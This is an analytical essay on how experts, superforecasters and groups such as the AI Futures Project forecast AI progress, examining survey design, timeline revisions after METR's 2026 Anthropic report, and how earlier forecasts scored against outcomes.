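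LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, ignores a tenth of the tasks in each job and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. AI Impacts requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything, including plumbing and surgery. LEAP's event should therefore come first, yet its experts dated it eight years later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave in 2024 for machines doing every task. Two of LEAP's conditions, commercial availability and the vote, push its date back. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of experts and the way each question prompts them.

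### How large an effect by 2040

Wave 8 also repeated a question from mid-2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An expert who moves 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 raises their own average by 0.2, so a rise of that size is a noticeable change over nine months. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

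The Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. One point is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so even these participants may have changed their views substantially. About a quarter of the panel moved by more than a point, with 15% moving up and 11% moving down, and much of this movement cancelled out in the average.

### The dispute over three scenarios

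LEAP's first wave described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The Institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The question asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred, so their answers were not probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal works through why this matters.

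Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 17% to choose it, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share she should expect is (0.1 × 80%) + (0.9 × 17%), or about 23%. A second panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, would also answer 23%. The published figure can't distinguish the two, although the second panelist considers rapid progress more than twice as likely as the first does.

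The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, 23% in this example. Under absolute error, it would be the more likely of the two shares, 17%. Few people would work this out during a survey whose scenarios alone filled more than three pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Other panelists may also have answered with their own probability, so nobody can say exactly what the 23% measures.

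The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote provides something to score forecasts against. Its researchers also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that their main findings had other support. titotal accepted both points but would have asked for a plain probability as well, and used the vote only for scoring. The AGI question in Wave 8 improves on the earlier one by asking for a probability, though it is still the probability of a vote.

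Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mix-up over probabilities, also argued in a comment on titotal's post that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists had no slower option. If the slowest of three options is already ambitious, people may treat that much progress as the minimum.

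The Institute replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That answers the logical objection but not the psychological one, which could be tested by giving some panelists a fourth, slower scenario. Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by 2030 at less than 1 in 1,000, which already looks far too low for software. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. By May 2026, METR had measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts about three hours, and the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is always longer. The robots are a better example for the objection. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

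### Why the answers change slowly

The task date in the AI Impacts surveys moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and LEAP's averages rose by a fraction of a point during a year of rapid progress. An average can change too little even when the individual forecasters don't underreact, but these small changes could have several other explanations.

Anchoring on earlier answers is the most obvious candidate for LEAP, where the same people return. A panelist who remembers saying "technology of the decade" may be reluctant to move two levels. But a quarter of the panelists moved by more than a point, some up and some down, so they seem more likely to have forgotten their earlier answers or never held them firmly.

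Personal anchoring can't explain much in the AI Impacts surveys, because so few people took part twice. Respondents may instead share a habit. Alexander cites "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away, which is soon enough to be interesting but too late for anyone to hold them to it. Between 2016 and 2022, every date would have moved six years later if respondents always gave the same number of years, and none would have moved if they had stuck to their dates. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. But the predicted wait until AI can do every task shrank from 45 years to 38, so the habit is at most part of the explanation.

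Infrequent surveys make opinion seem to change more slowly than it does. Six years passed between the first two AI Impacts surveys, and even the newest one, if cited today, gives views from December 2024. LEAP runs every month but rotates its questions, and it first repeated its 2040 question after nine months. In such data, a steady change in opinion would look the same as a sudden jump the week before the survey.

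The choice of respondents affects the level of the forecasts more clearly than their speed. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying people about $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people left in protest at the questions. Where respondents studied matters more. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those with North American degrees expected it in 74. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply, which probably made the overall date slightly too late.

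Leaving out AI laboratory staff could make a larger difference. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff at Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff see more of the evidence, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the survey can't separate these two effects. If staff learn of faster progress first but rarely answer academic surveys, the forecasts in those surveys will shift late even if everyone who does answer is paying attention.

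Finally, experts may be right to expect slow effects. Electrification took decades to change factories, and someone could become much more optimistic about AI's abilities while barely changing her forecast of its effect on society by 2040. This is a reasonable defence of the small movement on the Richter scale, but not of the AI Impacts forecasts, because those questions exclude adoption. Slow adoption also can't explain why LEAP's experts set their forecasts for a programming benchmark too low (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*) or why experts underestimated AI progress in general (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

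The Anthropic survey gives another reason to doubt that people disagree mainly about adoption. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. But Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. The two groups seem to have similar views of what capable AI would do to jobs but expect it at very different times.

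## A small team that revises every quarter: the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The team's best-known work, *AI 2027* (April 2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team publishes its dates, the model behind them and its reasons for each change, so readers can see what moved the forecast, which they can't learn from a survey average or a crowd median.

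The team forecasts three main milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

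| Published | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median for Automated Coder | Other milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (for a slightly stronger "superhuman coder") | Intelligence explosion: 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| End of December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Superintelligence: 2034 (the team's model) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | TED-AI: about 1.5 years earlier than in December |
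| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed | Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| 10 November 2026 | 2027 or earlier (implied) | 2027 or earlier (implied) | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 (all authors); TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

A third author, Brendan Halstead, published his first dates in the summer of 2026. He put the chance that Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 at 60%, and by January 2035 at 80%. The November update gives dates only for the stronger milestones. But a company that no longer needs human researchers presumably doesn't need human programmers either, so the Automated Coder medians can hardly be later than 2027.

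Newspapers exaggerated the move to later dates at the end of 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years from 2027. But 2027 was the year of the scenario, and Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when he published it. In the new year he gave his date as "around 2030". The team then published a correction saying that it had never been confident of 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the correction.

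AI progress in 2025 was a little faster than the long-run trend by the measure the team relied on most, the length of software task that the best model could complete half the time. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that this length rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in a year. Progress was still slower than in *AI 2027*, the team's own scenario, with which it was comparing events.

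The dates are also not strictly comparable from one update to the next. Since the summer of 2026, the team has assumed in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Its supplementary notes implied that earlier dates allowed for such a slowdown, although some members were already assuming there would be none.

### From task length to a date

The original model starts from METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

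The forecaster then needs to estimate the horizon's doubling time and the threshold at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years of human work to one year.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 63 minutes. A horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, is 12.5 doublings away. At 5.5 months per doubling, a model would reach it in late 2031. At 4 months, the date is April 2030, about a year and a half earlier. At that faster pace, lowering the threshold to one working year removes only 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward another six months, to the autumn of 2029.

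Even autumn 2029 is well after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, because in his model the doublings get faster. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same calculation gives about May 2028. This assumption brings the date forward by more than a year, and past data can't confirm or rule it out, since a slight acceleration is hard to see in a handful of noisy points. The current doubling time also depends on which AI models the forecaster includes. METR's original estimate was seven months, while *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

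Two changes in the April revision also came partly from the same observation of Opus 4.6, though both may be right. The model's score helped to shorten the doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered his threshold because the model had impressed him.

Critics had objected to this use of the time horizon from the start. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, argued that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. He also complained that METR's public messages had dropped the qualifications in its technical paper. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued more narrowly that the trend provides little evidence about AGI because all the tasks are in software. The measurements have also become less precise as models have improved, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them.

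The team accepted much of this. It acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In the summer of 2026, it added two other ways to estimate the date.

### Coding speed and revenue

The team now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo thought uplift was 2x in the summer, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months instead, the date would be about November 2027.

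The team got the 3.5-month figure from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after correcting for one unusually strong model. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both thought the growth was slower.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Each author then assigns weights to the three methods. The full model goes on to simulate the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, within limits set by computing power and human labour.

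Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to each, and someone who already expects 2028 may find inputs that lead to 2028 more plausible. The authors recognise this risk and say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

### The report behind the November revision

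METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that number very uncertain.

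Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Benchmark scores were rising roughly 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which brings the total to 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

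The result depends on which figure in METR's range is used. With the same 80% share, an overall speed-up of 1.3 leaves only about 1.24 for AI, which would have surprised hardly anyone. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the true AI speed-up is about 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is about 1.25. If METR's estimate was five times as likely in the first case as in the second, she should raise the 4% to 17%. She would reach even odds only if the estimate were 24 times as likely. The team must therefore consider METR's evidence very strong, or have lost faith in the model that produced the 4%. They have clearly lost some faith in it, because they list possible reasons why it went wrong and admit that they reached no firm conclusion.

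The update offers several routes to a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
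| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share most of their evidence. Every row depends on figures from one company, so counting them as five independent confirmations would be misleading.

Perhaps three separate facts underlie this: benchmark scores rose faster, training compute didn't grow faster, and staff report that AI helps them a great deal.

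The benchmark scores are the firmest of these, though the trend depends on only a few models. Released models alone had already shown a speed-up of about 1.7, and adding three unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The result also depends on which model is treated as the start of the faster trend. Anthropic's own figures in April gave a speed-up of 1.86 starting from Opus 4.5 and 4.28 starting from Opus 4.6. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

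The staff reports are much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees put their own speed-up at around 12 times in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers had wrongly believed that AI made them faster. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted a speed-up, with economists expecting time savings of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38% (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*).

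Outsiders can't yet check the most important part because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

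Some checks are possible without those secrets. When Anthropic releases the three models, other testers can score them on tasks the company hasn't seen. Anthropic could also publish, as OpenAI has, how well its models predict text in pretraining, a measure that is harder to improve by practising for particular benchmarks. It could also ask its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI tools, which is a more demanding question than how much faster they feel.

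### The case against 2027

When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. By the same reasoning, if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI. He doubts that the researchers would agree. However, the OpenAI comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

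His other main explanation is that computing power for experiments may have grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic had twice as much for experiments as its earlier trend implied, Greenblatt's model suggests this alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

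Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range but well below its central estimate of two. He expects the true effect of AI on researchers to be somewhat larger than the OpenAI answers suggest. If extra experiments account for a factor of 1.24 in the measured 1.9, about 1.5 remains for AI and everything else, which is less than 1.7 but still more than most forecasters expected. His objection therefore weakens the case for the November revision but does not eliminate it.

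Lifland and colleagues concede that self-reports may be too optimistic. But ignoring them wouldn't obviously make the forecast later, because the trend in self-reported speed-up gives a later date than any of their other methods.

Their answer on TED-AI is weaker. METR studied the speed of AI research, and Tadepalli points out that this can't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon lead to one that beats experts in every other field. That step may require data from outside computing, which takes time to collect. In the summer, they made some allowance for such delays when Halstead imposed a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulated futures. But giving TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 still means assuming that the step is usually short.

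The milestones are also hard to verify because they depend on what a company would prefer in a choice it will probably never face. Even at the end of 2027, outsiders may disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived.

### Why so many forecasters moved in November

Other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

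The simplest explanation is that the forecasters responded to the same evidence. METR's report was new to everyone outside Anthropic and METR, and Lifland and colleagues name it as their biggest reason. Patel gave a different major reason, AI's rapid advance in mathematics, but both may reflect the same stronger models. If the forecasters responded only to shared evidence, their agreement is real but should count as roughly one judgement of that evidence.

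Copying would make the agreement even weaker evidence. These forecasters read and cite each other, and some say openly that they defer to others. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first described his dates by how close they were to Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, then rechecked his numbers and found that he had misjudged where he stood. He added that his views weren't very stable. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said that many people also moved to later dates in 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was (HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026)).

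In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi favours the explanation that many people were correcting their failure to update earlier. He argues that the laboratories had been saying much the same thing for months. He made only a minor revision himself and still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

The public record partly supports him. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the growth in code that Anthropic's researchers must be more than twice as productive, although some of his colleagues disagreed. The speed-up of 1.7 in benchmark scores was public before METR's report came out.

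But some older evidence pointed the other way. In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR later concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The best evidence wasn't public, so a forecaster who had trusted the August statement wasn't slow to recognise it.

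The team's quarterly schedule also makes late recognition look worse than it is. Readers saw the effect of three months of news in a single revision, so a forecaster who changed her mind a little each week would have looked just as abrupt on the same schedule.

The publication dates could help separate the explanations. METR published on 5 November and the AI Futures Project on 10 November, so anyone who moved between those days can't have been copying the team's new forecast. Metaculus timestamps every prediction, so it could compare changes made between those dates with later ones. A better test would be to give METR's report to forecasters who hadn't read it and show a random half of them the team's new dates. If that half ended up much closer to 2027 than the rest, copying would explain part of the movement.

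Detecting late recognition requires knowing what each forecaster expected METR to find. A forecaster who expected a speed-up of 1.8 and read that it was 1.9 learned little from the headline figure, so a three-year change in her median must have come mostly from evidence she already had. The AI Futures Project had published a probability in advance, and it gave the result less than a 4% chance, so the result was a real surprise by its own model. Few of the others who changed their forecasts in November had left a comparable record.

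## Forecasts that have come due

Several large groups made precise forecasts in earlier years, and some of their questions now have answers. One of these groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, closing it a month before ChatGPT came out. Participants answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

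### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts when it announced the scores, although an earlier post from the Institute, Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), has the two numbers the other way round. Four of the resolved questions were about AI's results on tests and in a contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

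| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57-subject exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. How much this counts against them depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, and each column is treated as one person's forecasts, the experts' probabilities make the full set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' do. A reader who started out undecided between the two views should then be 98% sure of the experts'. But all four results came from the same few years of progress in language models. If they amount to a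 single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3, and the reader should be only about 74% sure.

The Olympiad result also involved some luck. Experts had expected an AI to win gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In 2025 Google's and OpenAI's systems each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. One more hard problem on the exam could have delayed the medal by a year. A forecast of 2.3% is still hard to defend, but the role of luck is a reason not to judge forecasters on this question alone.

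Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared overall. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million. The experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology,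 as well as knowledge of AI.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the 38 questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on those questions, though it would have done very badly on MATH. An overall score from this tournament is therefore a poor guide to anyone's skill at forecasting AI.

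Forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the first results were so high that the forecasts had given them little probability. By the second year, Sarma and colleagues write, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Feedback seems to have helped the people who followed the field most closely.

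### A better year

At about the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI checked the answers:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; strong human = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
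| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters probably did better mainly because they looked one year ahead, while the tournament's participants looked up to three, and an error in the growth rate compounds. If a quantity doubles each year and a forecaster expects it to grow by 50%, the forecast will be 25% too low after one year and 58% too low after three.

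Some respondents also had new evidence, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. The near-perfect 40% is thus partly an average of answers that were too low and too high. Epoch AI calls the later answers a slight overreaction. The median moved about a third further than it needed to, but still ended up much closer to the outcome.

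The participants also differed from the tournament's. Almost three quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so a year of fast progress didn't seem far-fetched to them. Yet optimism can't have been the whole explanation, because participants with dates after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those with earlier dates, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the later group was optimistic by most standards, since 90% of all participants expected such machines by 2040.

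Some participants had argued that laboratories would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, for fear of drawing attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack. The OSWorld miss is harder to interpret because the test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in a July update, so the final score isn't easily compared with earlier ones.

The same crowd did worse on revenue than on benchmarks, underestimating revenue by almost half over an equally short horizon. The survey's starting figure was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many participants assumed two- to threefold growth, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

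Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so it was not scored.

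### Todd's review of 18 months

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened since early 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies, he found, had expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and readers would have done well to take their "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

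Revenue is one of his main examples. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

His other main example is his own forecasts for FrontierMath. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had forecast even lower scores than he did. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%.

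Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the one AI Digest's readers had made some months earlier for the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his error. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Second, he added where he should have multiplied. During exponential growth, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated that step as two points at any level.

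The review is useful but informal. Todd chose the examples, he is one of the forecasters he grades, and no single scoring rule covers all the groups. Superforecasters gave numbers for fixed dates, but company heads mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, and a reviewer can read those remarks generously or harshly.

The timing of the review also favours finding underestimates. Todd scored several forecasts in October 2026 that were for the end of that year. When a quantity mostly rises, a forecast that is too low can be shown to be wrong early, but one that is too high can be shown to be wrong only at the deadline. Revenue had reached $100 billion by July, so a forecast of $90 billion was already known to be too low. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion for leading laboratories' revenue may be too high, but nobody can show that until the year is over. His finding on FrontierMath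 avoids this problem, since a score of 94% in 2026 shows that any forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, but his ranking of the groups is less secure.

### Time horizons and the Millennium problems

LEAP's panelists underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon would grow. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, they forecast the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

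The experts' median implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate of the doubling time, but by then the recent figure was about half as long. The median looks like a sensible extrapolation of an outdated trend. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six, and in October he thought that was on track. The experts also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, although even at the seven-month pace, models would get from the Mythos result to eight hours by early 2027.

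The panel's best-known mathematics question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd notes that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had been more doubtful, with a median date of about 2054 for this kind of feat. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

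OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 (Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

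The panel's dates were much too late for the mathematics itself, but its forecast for 2027 may still score almost perfectly under the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and put the chance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. A similar delay would put recognition of the Riemann proof in 2033 or later, and the 2030 question would also resolve No.

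LEAP's rules raise a further difficulty because five specialist mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news also came of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If Masullo's draft is correct, some of the five might reasonably conclude that people would have proved it without AI. The Clay Institute hasn't decided about the prize, and its president says the prize rules date from a "pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

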